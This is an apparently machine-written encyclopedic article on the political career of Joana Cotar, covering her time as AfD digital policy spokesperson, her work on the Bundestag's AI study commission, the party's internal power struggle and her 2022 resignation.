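# Joana Cotar's political career: from AfD digital policy spokesperson to independent member of the Bundestag

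## Work before politics and the path to the Bundestag, to 2017

Joana Cotar (born 6 April 1973) is a German politician who sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 24 October 2017 to 25 March 2025. She was elected for the Alternative for Germany (AfD). Critics of the eurozone bailouts founded the party in 2013, and it has since moved well to the right. Cotar became its parliamentary spokesperson on digital policy, including artificial intelligence, and sat for a time on its federal executive board. She left the AfD in November 2022 but kept her seat.

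Cotar's career involved both digital policy, a fairly technical field in which the new party had to work out a position almost from nothing, and a long quarrel over what kind of party the AfD should be. It also shows how German parliamentary law works in practice. Although Cotar won her seat through a party list, nobody could take it away when she broke with the party.

### Early life and work

Cotar was born in Pitești, in southern Romania, and holds a Magister Artium degree, according to Bundestag master data reproduced by OpenSanctions, an open database of people in public office. She says she has a German mother and a Romanian father, and that the family fled to Germany when she was five to escape the regime of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler overthrown in the 1989 revolution. That would put the flight in 1978 or early 1979. It is relevant to her political career because, when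 she left the AfD, one of her accusations was that the party was close to dictatorships.

Cotar passed the Abitur, the school-leaving examination that qualifies students for university, in Friedberg, north of Frankfurt, in 1993. She then studied German and political science at the University of Mannheim until 1999 for a Magister, at that time the usual first degree in the humanities in Germany. As a student she belonged to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the large centre-right party, and sat on the board of its branch for two inner-city districts of Mannheim, among the lowest levels of party office in Germany. The AfD was therefore her second party, and she had some experience of how a party committee works long before 2013.

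After university she worked as an event manager for financial institutions in Germany and Switzerland and later as a freelance project manager. She also advised clients on feng shui for a while. Between her time in the student branch in Mannheim and the founding of the AfD, she held no party post, did not work in a member's office and did not run for election.

### The flyer of May 2011

In *Inside Bundestag*, a book about her years in parliament, Cotar (2026) writes that she stood alone at the edge of a demonstration in Frankfurt in May 2011 and handed out flyers she had printed herself. She says she had watched the news and the Bundestag debates with growing frustration and wanted to do something, however small.

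The book reprints the text, which attacks politicians who govern against their own people and think only of themselves, their office and their pay. It then lists grievances and, towards the end, calls on readers to take to the streets and get loud. The list includes Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, the defence minister who had resigned that March over plagiarism in his doctoral thesis, and Thilo Sarrazin, a former central banker whose 2010 book on immigration had caused a national row. Only their names are given, so it is unclear whether Cotar objected to Guttenberg's conduct or to the campaign against him. The other items are policy matters: the European rescue fund for indebted euro states, E10 petrol with its higher share of ethanol, the waste of tax money, the debates over unemployment benefit, a health insurance reform and the ban on old-style light bulbs. Nothing on the list concerns the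 internet or data, the field in which she later made her name.

The flyer reads that nothing is "alternativlos", or without an alternative. Chancellor Angela Merkel had used that word to defend the euro rescue, and the founders of the AfD responded to it two years later with the name of their party. This suggests that Cotar was close to the AfD's first theme before the party existed.

Cotar's own account is the only evidence for this scene. It comes from a book published fifteen years later, which argues that parties have made the state their prey. The 2011 flyer makes much the same complaint, so it suits the book's argument as an opening. But the details fit the month she gives, since Guttenberg had resigned in March and E10 petrol had reached German filling stations early that year. It seems reasonable to accept that the flyer was real, but to be more careful about her later view of it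 as the first step on a direct path to the Bundestag.

### Two years in the Hessian party

The AfD was founded in February 2013 and had only months to build the branches it needed for the elections of 22 September, when voters in Hesse, the state around Frankfurt, voted for both the state parliament and the Bundestag. Cotar joined the party that year, and shortly afterwards the members elected her co-chair in Hesse. She could hardly have risen so quickly in an older party, where local office-holders would already have been waiting for the post.

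She gave up the post in July 2014, saying she no longer wanted to support the formal warnings that Gunther Nickel, who led the state party with her, was issuing to other members. Such a warning is a mild sanction, but it can lead to harsher steps. A state chairman might have reason to use it, since the party was little more than a year old, with a wide mix of members and few established ways of dealing with those who embarrassed it. Cotar's objection is also understandable, because a leadership that warns members freely can use warnings to settle internal scores, though her statement does not establish that Nickel misused them.

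Cotar resigned her office two months after the AfD won 7.1 per cent in the European election of May 2014, when the party was gaining support. She remained a member, even when many others with a similar economic outlook left a year later. The Otto Brenner Stiftung (2017), a research foundation close to the German metalworkers' union, describes how the market-liberal wing around the party's founder, Bernd Lucke, split off in the summer of 2015 and how the AfD then moved clearly to the right under Frauke Petry. Although many observers had expected the party to fail, it entered five more state parliaments in 2016, during the dispute over refugees, with double-digit results that included 24.3 per cent in Saxony-Anhalt. By the summer of 2017 it sat in 13 of the 16 state parliaments.

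Cotar therefore made her parliamentary career in an AfD that had changed since she joined. By her own account of her aims in 2017, she wanted a lean state that kept to its core tasks, which would have suited Lucke's party well enough. She also supported closing the borders to migrants, so the party's move to the right was no obstacle for her on that question. In 2016 she won her first elected public office, a seat on the district council of Gießen, which decides on district matters such as school buildings and local transport.

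### State lists and the five per cent threshold

Each voter in a Bundestag election has two votes, the first for a constituency candidate and the second for a party. The second vote largely determines how many seats each party receives. A party ranks its candidates on a list in each of the sixteen federal states, and its seats go to them from the top down, skipping those who have already won a constituency. Voters cannot change the order, so for a politician without a safe constituency, the decisive contest takes place months before the election, at the party meeting that votes on the list.

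A party must also pass a threshold to win seats from its list. In 2017, the Bundestag threshold was five per cent of valid second votes nationwide, or three constituency wins. For Hesse's state parliament, the threshold is five per cent of the votes cast in the state.

The five per cent threshold first kept Cotar out of parliament in 2013, when she was sixth on the AfD's list for the Hessian state election. The party won 4.1 per cent of the vote and no seats. The Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal party, narrowly passed the threshold in the same election with 5.0 per cent and received six seats, so one more percentage point would probably have given Cotar the last of the AfD's seats.

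In the Bundestag election held the same day, the AfD took 176,319 second votes in Hesse, or 5.6 per cent, according to the state returning officer's figures printed in a municipal gazette, the Hochland-Mitteilungsblatt (*Endgültiges Ergebnis der Bundestagswahl in Hessen*, 2017). The same electorate had put the party below five per cent in the state election. The Hessian result did not get the AfD into the Bundestag, because the federal five per cent threshold applies to the national total. The 2013 total can be calculated from the changes reported in the Bundeswahlleiter's record of the next election, *Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag am 24. September 2017* (2017). The AfD had 2,056,985 of 43,726,856 valid second votes, or 4.7 per cent, some 129,000 short of the roughly 2,186,000 it needed.

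Cotar ran for the Bundestag in 2017. The AfD in Hesse first elected her to third place on its state list, but had to repeat the whole list election because of irregularities. At the second meeting, on 13 and 14 May 2017, she won second place.

A 2017 paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service, helps explain why the AfD in Hesse went through everything again instead of correcting only the faulty part. German law treats the choice of candidates as part of the public election and sets rules for it. For instance, only party members who live in the area concerned may vote on candidates, while a party is freer in choosing its own board. In the research service's view, if an assembly of delegates that draws up a list had the wrong people in it, repeating only the ballots that might have affected the ranking is not enough. A properly composed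 assembly has to vote on the whole list again. The paper deals with the general case and with assemblies of delegates, so it cannot establish what had gone wrong in Hesse. A party with a defective list risks having the state's election committee refuse it, and without a list the AfD would have had no realistic way of winning seats in Hesse.

On 24 September 2017 the CDU won 17 of the 22 Hessian constituencies and the Social Democrats (SPD) won the other five, so the AfD's seats there came from its state list. The party took 398,712 second votes in Hesse, or 11.9 per cent, more than double its share four years before. Nationally it reached 12.6 per cent. The Bundeswahlleiter records six list seats for the AfD in Hesse, for places one to six. Cotar was elected, and would have been from third place as well. The repeat vote therefore improved her standing in the state party but did not affect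 whether she entered the Bundestag.

In her book Cotar calls her election a surprise, but by the autumn of 2017 her second place on the AfD's Hesse list was close to a safe seat. After the state elections of 2016, the party was likely to pass five per cent nationally. It went on to win six seats in Hesse, one for roughly every 66,000 votes. At that rate two seats required about 133,000 votes, fewer than the party had won in the state even in 2013. The word "surprise" may be fair over a longer period, because when Cotar stood on a pavement with home-made flyers in 2011, she could not have expected to be a member of parliament six years later.

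### The seat, the parliamentary group and the free mandate

The Bundestag that Cotar joined had 709 members, more than any before it. Das Parlament, the Bundestag's own newspaper, reported delight in the AfD, which was entering for the first time and announced that it would "hunt" the next government. Cotar recalls that she and her colleagues hoped to limit the power of the parties, cut back the swollen parliamentary apparatus and return power to the people.

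Members of one party can form a parliamentary group (Fraktion) if they make up at least five per cent of the Bundestag. In 2017 that meant 36 members, and the AfD had won 94 seats. A group sends members to committees, divides up speaking time, introduces bills, submits written questions that the government must answer, and receives public money for staff. A court found, in a decision summarised by the lawyer Jasper Prigge, that members exercise their mandate partly through their groups, so voters have an interest in knowing how the groups use this money. As a new member who soon took up digital policy, Cotar depended on the AfD group for a committee seat and speaking time.

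A member's seat does not depend on belonging to a parliamentary group. Article 38 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes members representatives of the whole people, bound by no instructions and subject only to their conscience. Lawyers call this the free mandate. A group can press its members to vote with the rest and expel them if they refuse, but neither the group nor the party can recall them from parliament. The constitution gives list members and constituency winners the same mandate, on the view that a member who could lose the seat by contradicting the party would be only its delegate. Critics argue that list members who leave their party should give up their seats to the next person on the list. In Cotar's case, they can point out that hardly anyone in Hesse had voted for her by name and that the 398,712 second votes went to the AfD.

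Frauke Petry, the AfD's co-leader, had won a constituency in Saxony. On the morning after the election, before the party's parliamentary group had met, she told a press conference that she would not sit with it. She left the party soon afterwards but remained a member of the Bundestag until 2021.

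## Digital policy spokesperson and work on artificial intelligence

Unlike Petry, Cotar joined the AfD's parliamentary group, which sent her to the Bundestag's digital committee, then called Digital Agenda. The Bundestag had created this committee in the previous term, before the AfD entered parliament.

### Spokesperson, lead member and chair

A parliamentary group's spokesperson on a subject presents the group's position in plenary debates and to the press. The group chooses its spokesperson without the Bundestag's involvement. A group's lead member on a committee (Obfrau) agrees on the committee's agenda and which experts to invite with her counterparts from the other groups. The committee chair calls and runs the meetings on behalf of members of all parties.

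Cotar was the AfD's *Obfrau* on the Bundestag's digital committee, one of the committee's six lead members. Some biographical accounts call her its chairwoman, but the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021), a closing account of the committee's work from 2017 to 2021, shows that others held the chair. The committee first elected Jimmy Schulz of the FDP, who died on 25 November 2019. His party colleague Manuel Höferlin succeeded him on 18 December. The error may come from the word *Obfrau*, which can also mean the chairwoman of a club or association.

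The publisher's text for Cotar's book describes her as digital policy spokesperson and lead member, which fits the committee's account. The exact dates of her time as spokesperson are less clear. She held the post by April 2021, and in the autumn of 2022 she was still listed first on several of the AfD's questions to the government about digital policy. Her role ended no later than that November, when she left the group.

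The committee had little power over legislation. In four years the plenary made it the lead committee for only four papers, which were digital or data strategies from the German government or the European Commission, and the committee merely took note of them. It spent most of its time on subjects it chose itself. Its members questioned Facebook about the misuse of user data by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and they heard from Facebook, Google and Twitter on the removal of posts under German law. Hearings on blockchain in 2018 and on Facebook's planned currency Libra in 2019 covered topics related to Bitcoin, the subject of Cotar's later campaign. Of the committee's 85 sittings, 74 were closed to the public, so there is no public record of much of what a lead member did there.

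### The study commission on artificial intelligence

Cotar also sat on the study commission on artificial intelligence, which the Bundestag set up in 2018. Its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts had to examine the effects of AI on society, the economy and the environment and recommend what lawmakers should do. Schröder and Röspel (2020), who both belonged to the commission, compiled extracts from its final report for readers in the trade unions. They count 94 sittings of the commission and its project groups. The report came out on 28 October 2020 and runs to some 800 pages.

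The commission concentrated on "weak" AI, systems for limited tasks that were already in use or looked realistic within a few years. It held that no existing system came close to human abilities and that such a system was very unlikely to emerge in the short or medium term. It therefore wrote mainly about learning systems, which people set up and which then adjust how they work by training on data.

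Its advice on regulation was fairly cautious. It recommended a common European approach with certification and approval procedures, but only for high-risk uses, and it warned against treating all AI as suspect. It was stricter about public authorities. Courts must be able to examine the reasons for an official decision, so an authority could not leave discretionary decisions to a learning system whose reasoning nobody can trace.

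The report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies. Schröder, a former board member of the services union ver.di, checked the report against 21 union demands and judged that it fully met 15. Petra Sitte of The Left abstained, and the weekly Jungle World quotes her objection that the report presented Germany's development only as competition with the United States and China.

Because the subject was broad, the commission divided into six project groups, which worked in parallel and wrote separate parts of the report with their own recommendations. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, a membership list from June 2020, lists one chair from each of the six parliamentary groups. Cotar chaired project group 6, on AI and the media, which covered social media, opinion formation and democracy. She was also an ordinary member of project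 group 1, on AI and the economy.

As chair of project group 6, Cotar had a part in organising its work, but she could not dictate the result. Only two of the group's thirteen full members, counting the experts, sat for the AfD, Cotar herself and Marc Jongen. The CDU/CSU had five and the SPD three.

### What the media group found

The group summarised its provisional findings in a paper dated 7 September 2020, which the Bundestag published. Its main concern was how platforms choose what people see. They collect large amounts of data on their users' behaviour, and AI systems use the data to predict which content will hold each user's attention. Newspapers funded by advertising also want attention, but they never had such detailed personal data or the means to target individuals. The group pointed out that users, researchers and supervisory authorities could not see how the systems selected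 content.

Many of the group's recommendations concerned access to data. It wanted large platforms to open interfaces through which journalists, researchers and market regulators could obtain it, subject to rules on who may see what. The group also favoured a binding limit on the behavioural data that campaigns may use for political microtargeting, the practice of showing different political advertisements to different groups of voters. Nobody had systematically studied in Germany or Europe whether social media produce "filter bubbles", in which people supposedly see only views like their own, so the group asked for research first.

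The group took a similar view of social bots, automated accounts that post comments to influence political debate. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply. The group considered it very unlikely that a bot could sway a debate by constantly posting automatically generated text, because political arguments depend heavily on context and their vocabulary keeps changing. That argument may have been fair in 2020, but it is much weaker now that language models can handle both.

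The group's remarks on automated journalism have aged similarly. Programs at the time inserted figures from tables of weather, traffic or sports results into stock phrases. The group expected people to keep doing research, interviews and commentary for the time being, and it recommended uniform labels for AI-generated texts. For deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people), it proposed an independent body to help newsrooms, police and others check where a recording came from and whether it was genuine.

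On free expression, the group advised most strongly against the routine use of upload filters without human control. A 2019 European copyright directive requires platforms to act against unlicensed uploads of protected works. Software can recognise a film or song quite reliably, even if someone has mirrored the picture or added noise. But it often cannot tell whether the user has a licence or is quoting the work in a permitted way, either of which would make the upload legal. The group raised much the same objection to filters against hate speech, which could not reliably deal with irony, parody or quotation, and insisted that they must not block lawful comments.

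These warnings fit the AfD's accusation that the government was restricting speech online, but other parts of the paper fit the party's positions less well. The group wanted public broadcasters to remain relevant and accepted among all ages and classes, whereas the AfD had campaigned in 2017 to abolish the compulsory fee that finances them. The group also wanted stronger state media authorities and considered a digital tax. The paper gives only the majority's position and leaves dissenting opinions to the final report. Cotar's post as chair is therefore not evidence that she supported every recommendation, and the total of 71 dissents does not show what she or other AfD members objected to.

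### Questions to the government

Cotar's own approach is easier to see in her minor interpellations. A parliamentary group or five per cent of the members can submit a minor interpellation (Kleine Anfrage), which is a set of written questions to the government. The president of the Bundestag forwards it to the government and asks for a written answer within fourteen days, but can extend the deadline. A ministry replies for the whole government, and the Bundestag publishes the questions and the answer. The Bundestag does not vote on minor interpellations and normally does not debate them.

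Submitting a set of questions as a parliamentary group is an easy way for an opposition party to make a ministry commit itself in writing, although the ministry decides how much to say and may answer several questions together. Cotar needed her group to do this, since a single member can put only individual questions to the government.

In the autumn of 2022, Cotar submitted parliamentary questions on several parts of the government's digital plans. One set dealt with the digitalisation of the state. The federal government's reply, *Zu den digitalpolitischen Zielen und Maßnahmen des Bundesministeriums des Innern*, states that Interior Minister Nancy Faeser had presented the underlying programme on 28 April 2022 and promised a more modern and more digital Germany that would be closer to its citizens. Two further sets dealt more with the language of the government's digital strategy than with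 administration.

### "Feminist digital policy"

The coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP had published that strategy in August 2022. It promised more diversity in the digital sector and closer attention to power structures in digital change. It also said the government would engage with approaches such as "feminist digital policy" to better understand the risks of digitalisation.

Cotar, Lenk and colleagues (2022) asked 17 questions about these passages in *Zu einer feministischen Digitalpolitik*, printed as paper 20/3994 on 14 October. They asked what the term meant, what evidence supported it, which outside organisations had helped to write the passage and how much money the government would spend on it. They also asked how it would affect the competitiveness of German companies and what a non-feminist digital policy would look like. The questions contain no demand, but they clearly reflect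 a suspicion that the government had adopted a slogan with little content.

In the seventh question, the only one that mentions AI, Cotar and her colleagues asked whether a feminist digital policy could help to detect and then correct "alleged" discrimination against certain social groups by AI algorithms. The word "alleged" leaves open whether such discrimination exists, although the study commission on which Cotar had sat two years earlier devoted part of its report to discrimination by AI systems.

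The Ministry for Digital and Transport replied on 17 November, nearly five weeks after publication. The Bundesregierung's *Zu einer feministischen Digitalpolitik* (2022) covers the 17 questions in eight answers. The ministry argued that digital policy is also social policy and that everyone should be able to use and shape digital technology regardless of sex. It referred to programmes that encourage girls and women to work in computing, and cited as evidence a study on the "digital gender gap" and research at the Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded institute that studies digitalisation. Officials from the ministries had drafted the strategy, and the 2023 budget contained no separate item for feminist digital policy.

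On AI, the ministry warned that unregulated digitalisation could lead to discrimination through new technologies and endanger privacy and other rights. It said a feminist digital policy deals with such problems, among others. Cotar and her colleagues had asked how this approach would find or correct a biased algorithm, but the ministry did not explain. It also put off the questions about consequences for the state and business because the government was still working on its definitions and measures.

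Cotar had a fair point that the government had put a concept into an official strategy and three months later could not say what would follow from it. But the ministry did identify a real problem. A system that learns from past decisions can repeat the unequal treatment in them, whether or not anyone calls the remedy feminist. Cotar questioned the label but offered no other way of dealing with the problem, although a minor interpellation leaves little room for proposals.

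### "Digital violence"

The other set of questions concerned a planned law against "digital violence". The coalition had announced the law in 2021, and its digital strategy described hate speech, disinformation and digital violence as dangers to fundamental rights. In *Zur digitalen Gewalt*, printed as paper 20/4221 on 2 November, Cotar, Lenk and von Storch (2022) asked 21 questions. They wanted a definition with examples, figures for the previous two years and an explanation of which gap in criminal law the new law would close.

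The three members went further by asking whether the term "digital violence" played down physical violence, and required the government to justify its answer either way. They also asked whether digital violence included state actions that aimed to manipulate or delegitimise free expression online, which would make the state a possible offender rather than the protector presented in the government's strategy. This question comes closest to the theme that the text for Cotar's book puts at the centre of her work in parliament: civil rights, digital freedom and opposition to state surveillance.

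The government's reply, apparently paper 20/4768, appeared after 17 November, when Cotar was leaving the AfD or had already left. The AfD motion *Für den Erhalt der Meinungsfreiheit auch im Internet* (Benkstein, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) quotes from it. According to the quoted passages, the government conceded that digital violence was not a legally defined term and used the expression for various attacks on people or groups over platforms, messaging services or email.

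That answer supported Cotar's doubts about the definition, but harm can be real even if the term for it is vague. In March 2021 the digital committee had held a hearing on digital violence against women and girls, which covered threats, identity theft, secret recordings and the connection between such acts and physical violence. The Left, which had submitted a motion for that hearing, also wanted a definition, but so that the authorities could record and combat the abuse, whereas Cotar's questions cast doubt on whether a law was necessary.

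In April 2023 the justice ministry published an outline of the law. It wanted to help people whose rights had been violated online find out who was responsible, partly by making it easier to obtain IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Courts would also be able to block a user's account under certain conditions. Benkstein and colleagues replied that existing criminal law was sufficient and that blocking an account amounted to censorship, because it prevents posts that have not yet been written. The first objection is weaker than the second, because criminal law does not help a victim who cannot identify the offender, which was the problem the ministry hoped to solve.

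Cotar did not sign the 2024 motion, so its demands are not hers, although she had already complained in her questions that the term plays down physical violence. The law progressed slowly. In April 2026 the Weizenbaum-Institut was still commenting on a ministry draft, and it recommended lowering the financial risks for people who go to court to identify an offender.

### Artificial intelligence after 2022

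After she left the AfD, Cotar remained on the digital committee, by then called Digital Affairs, as a member without a group. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023) lists her in that position for 8 November 2023, when the committee discussed the European Union's planned AI Act. The Left wanted the government to press for stricter rules, including treating all foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) as high-risk systems.

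Most of the other parties considered this too sweeping. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU argued that the risk depends on what people use a model for, and Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP feared that companies would stop developing such models in Europe. Tabea Rößner of the Greens, who had sat in Cotar's project group, saw great potential in generative AI but warned that it could speed up disinformation campaigns. For the AfD, Barbara Benkstein rejected the motion as overregulation that would burden small companies and start-ups. Cotar no longer belonged to the AfD group, so Benkstein's position does not indicate Cotar's opinion of the AI Act.

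At its next sitting, on 15 November, the committee was due to discuss the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of the most capable AI systems that Germany had joined earlier that month. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) again lists Cotar as a member, but this does not prove that she attended or spoke.

Neither of her interpellations on feminist digital policy and digital violence deals with the dangers of advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. No statement by her on that subject has been found, though her plenary speeches may contain one. The AfD group took it up after she had left parliament. In July 2025, *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen und Maßnahmen der Bundesregierung* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) asked the government about AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways.

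## The power struggle in the AfD and her departure in 2022

Alongside her work on digital policy, Cotar served on the AfD's federal executive board, where two camps were fighting over the party's course. She belonged to the camp around Jörg Meuthen, a member of the European Parliament who had led the party for years. The other camp formed around Tino Chrupalla, Meuthen's co-leader, and Alice Weidel, who co-led the parliamentary group.

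### Two camps on the executive board

Hensel (2022), in *Die AfD zwischen Gärung und Klärung*, traces the dispute to the state parliaments, where the AfD had developed in two directions. Many of its western politicians wanted to be a tough but constructive opposition that might one day join a coalition. In the east, a radical nationalist network called the "Wing" (Flügel), led by Björn Höcke of Thuringia, preferred outright opposition. It used parliament mainly for provocation and sought allies among extremist activists outside it. Hensel compares this with the quarrel between "Realos" and "Fundis" in the Greens of the 1980s, which the pragmatists eventually won.

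For a while the AfD benefited from having both currents because they appealed to different voters. That became harder when the domestic intelligence service, the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, began to watch parts of the party. Meuthen decided, rather late, to push extremists out to prevent or at least limit the surveillance. The expulsion proceedings divided the leadership and lost him allies on the board. Weidel, whose base in the party was fragile, made a tactical alliance with the Wing, which had formally dissolved in 2020 but survived as a network.

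The usual label for Meuthen's camp, "moderate", needs some care. A commentary by DW, Germany's international broadcaster, called his change of course strategic rather than moral. In 2017 he had described the Wing as an important part of the party's soul, and by 2020 he was publicly worrying that it was losing the party votes. Cotar was not a centrist either. She wanted the borders closed to migrants and saw a danger of an overbearing state in the coronavirus measures, which Weidel also attacked. The camps differed more over whom the party should tolerate in its ranks. Cotar had touched on this in November 2019, when she told the broadcaster ZDF that an antisemitic course had no place in Germany.

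### The 2021 vote on the lead candidates

At the end of March 2021, Cotar's name came up as a possible lead candidate for that year's Bundestag election, alongside Chrupalla. The pairing would have united the two camps. Cotar says she contacted Chrupalla several times and that he did not respond. He teamed up with Weidel instead. Cotar's account is the only source for the unanswered messages, but if it is accurate, she was still willing that spring to campaign beside the man she later criticised in public.

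Cotar then ran with Joachim Wundrak, a retired air force general whose candidacy Meuthen welcomed. The members voted online, and the party announced the result on 25 May 2021. Weidel and Chrupalla won with about 71 per cent, according to Rushton's *Hardliners picked to lead far-right AfD into German general election* and Reuters (2021). An agency report in The Local gives 70.03 per cent, possibly a one-digit error. Cotar and Wundrak therefore received at most 30 per cent, and less if some members rejected both pairs.

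The result was a clear defeat for Meuthen. In DW's *Germany's far-right AfD slides further rightward* (2021), the political scientist Frank Decker predicted that Meuthen would not survive as leader at the next party conference. The vote shows less clearly how many members shared Cotar's views. Some may simply have preferred the better-known pair, because her opponents were a party leader and a leader of the parliamentary group, while she was known mainly for digital policy and Wundrak did not sit in the Bundestag. But Weidel and Chrupalla had also taken a harder line at the party conference in April, where they supported a complete ban on refugees bringing their families to Germany, and the members still chose them.

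In the September election the AfD fell to 10.3 per cent and lost 11 seats, according to DW's *Germany* (2022). Cotar came fifth in the Frankfurt am Main II constituency with 4.61 per cent of the vote but returned to the Bundestag through the Hessian state list, as in 2017. To win another term, she would again need a good place on that list, and party members had just voted heavily for her opponents.

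### From Meuthen's exit to the Riesa conference

Meuthen announced on 11 October 2021 that he would not stand for the leadership again, as DW's *Moderate AfD co-leader Meuthen gives up* (2021) reported. Because of the pandemic, the party cancelled the December conference that was to elect his successor. He left the AfD on 28 January 2022. DW's *Far-right AfD co-chair Jörg Meuthen quits party* (2022) quotes him as saying that the party's heart was beating "very far to the right" and that he heard "totalitarian echoes" in it. He also said that parts of the party no longer adhered to Germany's free democratic order.

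Cotar contradicted him, telling the public radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk that the AfD was not shifting to the right, according to The European Conservative, which described her as Meuthen's earlier favourite for the lead candidacy. She was still on the board, so she had an obvious reason to defend the party on the day its leader left. Hensel adds that the manner of Meuthen's exit offended his companions and brought former opponents closer together. Her denial may therefore have been tactical, but it may also have been her honest opinion, and nothing she said publicly that winter suggests otherwise.

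After disappointing state elections in the spring of 2022, Cotar and other AfD members of the Bundestag openly criticised Chrupalla, although he was about to stand for re-election. Meuthen's remaining supporters accused Chrupalla of having no answer to the party's loss of voters and members. His friendly line towards Russia also drew criticism, especially in the western branches.

Chrupalla prepared well for the party conference in Riesa, Saxony, from 17 to 19 June. Shortly beforehand he presented a list of candidates for the board that combined Wing sympathisers with politicians from the more conventional camp who were ready to work with them. It included none of Meuthen's followers. Candidates on the list won eight of the fourteen board seats. Chrupalla beat Norbert Kleinwächter, a member of the Bundestag, by only 53 per cent to 36, while Weidel defeated Nicolaus Fest, a member of the European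 Parliament, by 67 per cent to 21.

Cotar did not stand for the board again. Neither did Beatrix von Storch, Alexander Wolf and Joachim Paul, who had supported Meuthen when he had the Wing politician Andreas Kalbitz expelled. More than a third of the delegates voted against Chrupalla, so a critic of his could still find support in the party, though hardly a majority. About 60 per cent of the conference also voted to remove Zentrum Automobil, a workers' organisation widely regarded as far-right, from the AfD's list of groups incompatible with membership, which was nearly the opposite of what Meuthen had wanted.

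### The trip to occupied Ukraine

Three months later, on 19 September, German media reported that three AfD members of state parliaments planned to spend eight days in the Russian-occupied part of eastern Ukraine during a trip to Russia. They were Christian Blex from North Rhine-Westphalia and Daniel Wald and Hans-Thomas Tillschneider from Saxony-Anhalt. Blex said they wanted to see the humanitarian situation for themselves because Western reporting was one-sided. Cotar called the plan "unacceptable" and said she expected the federal board to take firm action.

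The board did act, at least in part. Winter (2022) writes in *Völkische Beobachter auf Reisen* that it demanded on the same day that the travellers disclose who had organised the trip and clear all communication about it in advance. Chrupalla said the party did not support the visit, and Weidel called it a private trip that did not represent the AfD's position. On 20 September news came that Russia would hold referendums on annexing the occupied regions, and the presence of German politicians would have looked like approval. The three broke off the trip that day, apparently under pressure from the federal party.

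The episode gives some support to both Cotar and the leadership. The leaders had stopped the visit within about a day, as she wanted. But the parliamentary group in Saxony-Anhalt had announced the trip in a press release, and Die Welt found that it had also paid for the flights. Wald and Tillschneider kept the backing of their state party, whereas most of Blex's colleagues in North Rhine-Westphalia moved to expel him from their group. AfD politicians had visited annexed Crimea for years, and the party's leaders had tolerated it as private travel. Cotar could reasonably conclude that the publicity embarrassed the leaders more than the purpose of the trip did.

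### Resignation and the dispute over her reasons

On 21 November 2022 Cotar announced that she was leaving the AfD. The free mandate allowed her to keep her seat. She said the party had crossed too many red lines and accused it of ingratiating itself with the "dictatorial and inhumane regimes" in Russia, China and now Iran. In a passage quoted by Blog der Republik, she called this unworthy of an "upright, democratic and patriotic party". She also complained of opportunism and constant bullying in the fight for posts and seats, and of corrupt networks inside the party. In an interview at the end of 2023, she said she had left because leading AfD officials were close to the Russian president.

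The Russian part of her case is the best documented. She had objected to the Ukraine trip two months before she left, and the dispute over Chrupalla's line was under way by the summer. Correctiv's *Alternative for Russia* traces the change in the party's programme. The AfD's 2014 European election manifesto described NATO as the pillar of transatlantic security. The main motion for its 2024 manifesto did not mention NATO and proposed that Germany seek observer status in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of states dominated by Russia and China. That motion came too late to influence Cotar's departure, but the party had continued in the direction she had complained about.

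AfD politicians had been travelling to Crimea long before 2022 and Cotar had stayed in the party, which raises fair doubt about whether its closeness to dictatorships was why she left. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 plausibly explains the timing, since it made contacts with Moscow far more serious. Her family's flight from Ceaușescu's Romania also makes it believable that the issue mattered to her, though it had not kept her from standing for the AfD in 2017 or 2021.

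There is less evidence for China. *Die AfD im Jahr 2024*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, recounts the arrest in April 2024 of an assistant to Maximilian Krah, an AfD member of the European Parliament, on suspicion of spying for China. Krah had joined the federal board at the Riesa conference, where Cotar left it. The arrest makes her warning look less far-fetched, but it concerned an employee and is little evidence of the party leadership's attitude in 2022. No comparable case involving Iran has come to light.

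Her accusations of bullying and corruption are harder to check because they describe a general condition and the quoted passages name no one. Dirk Spaniel, an opponent of Weidel in the Baden-Württemberg branch, later left with a similar complaint that leaders undermined internal democracy and demanded almost unconditional personal loyalty. His account lends hers some support, although both came from people on the losing side. In March 2026 taz, a left-leaning daily, reported on nepotism in the AfD that Chrupalla and Weidel would have preferred to ignore. This is consistent with Cotar's accusation of networks but cannot confirm what she had seen more than three years earlier. In her favour, she had already given up the Hessian co-chair over internal conduct in 2014, when she had little obvious to gain.

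No reply by Chrupalla or Weidel to Cotar's accusations is known. When Meuthen left, Weidel said that putting ideological reasons first and "throwing mud" at his old party did not speak well of his character. The National (2022) also reports her suspicion that he was trying to distract from an investigation into illegal donations, which he denied. That suspicion did not concern Cotar. According to Blog der Republik, circles close to the AfD tend to describe departures as a necessary cleansing. The leadership could have defended itself better by pointing out that the members had chosen between the two camps in 2021, that the delegates had done so again in 2022, and that the board had intervened against the Ukraine trip. On this view, what Cotar described as bullying was largely a series of lost votes.

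The sequence of events allows a sceptical reading of her exit. She lost the lead candidacy in May 2021, her most powerful ally left in January 2022, and in June she gave up her place on the board. Her prospects of another good place on a state list were probably poor. But by resigning she also gave up a working role in the parliamentary group; her questions on digital violence had appeared less than three weeks earlier. And if disappointment over Riesa was her main reason for leaving, it is odd that she waited another five months.

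A more serious criticism is that Cotar, in explaining her departure, attacked the party's foreign policy and internal conduct but did not repeat Meuthen's charge that parts of it had left the democratic order. The omission seems consistent with her earlier statements. In April 2021, while seeking the lead candidacy, she called Thomas Haldenwang, the head of the domestic intelligence service, a "puppet". She said the announcement that his office would treat the whole AfD as a suspected case of right-wing extremism was meant to influence voters before the election. Yet DW reported that the service had by then compiled about 1,000 pages of evidence on the Wing. Meuthen's attempt to expel extremists also made sense only if the party had some. Cotar had supported his camp while rejecting the official finding that gave its strategy much of its urgency.

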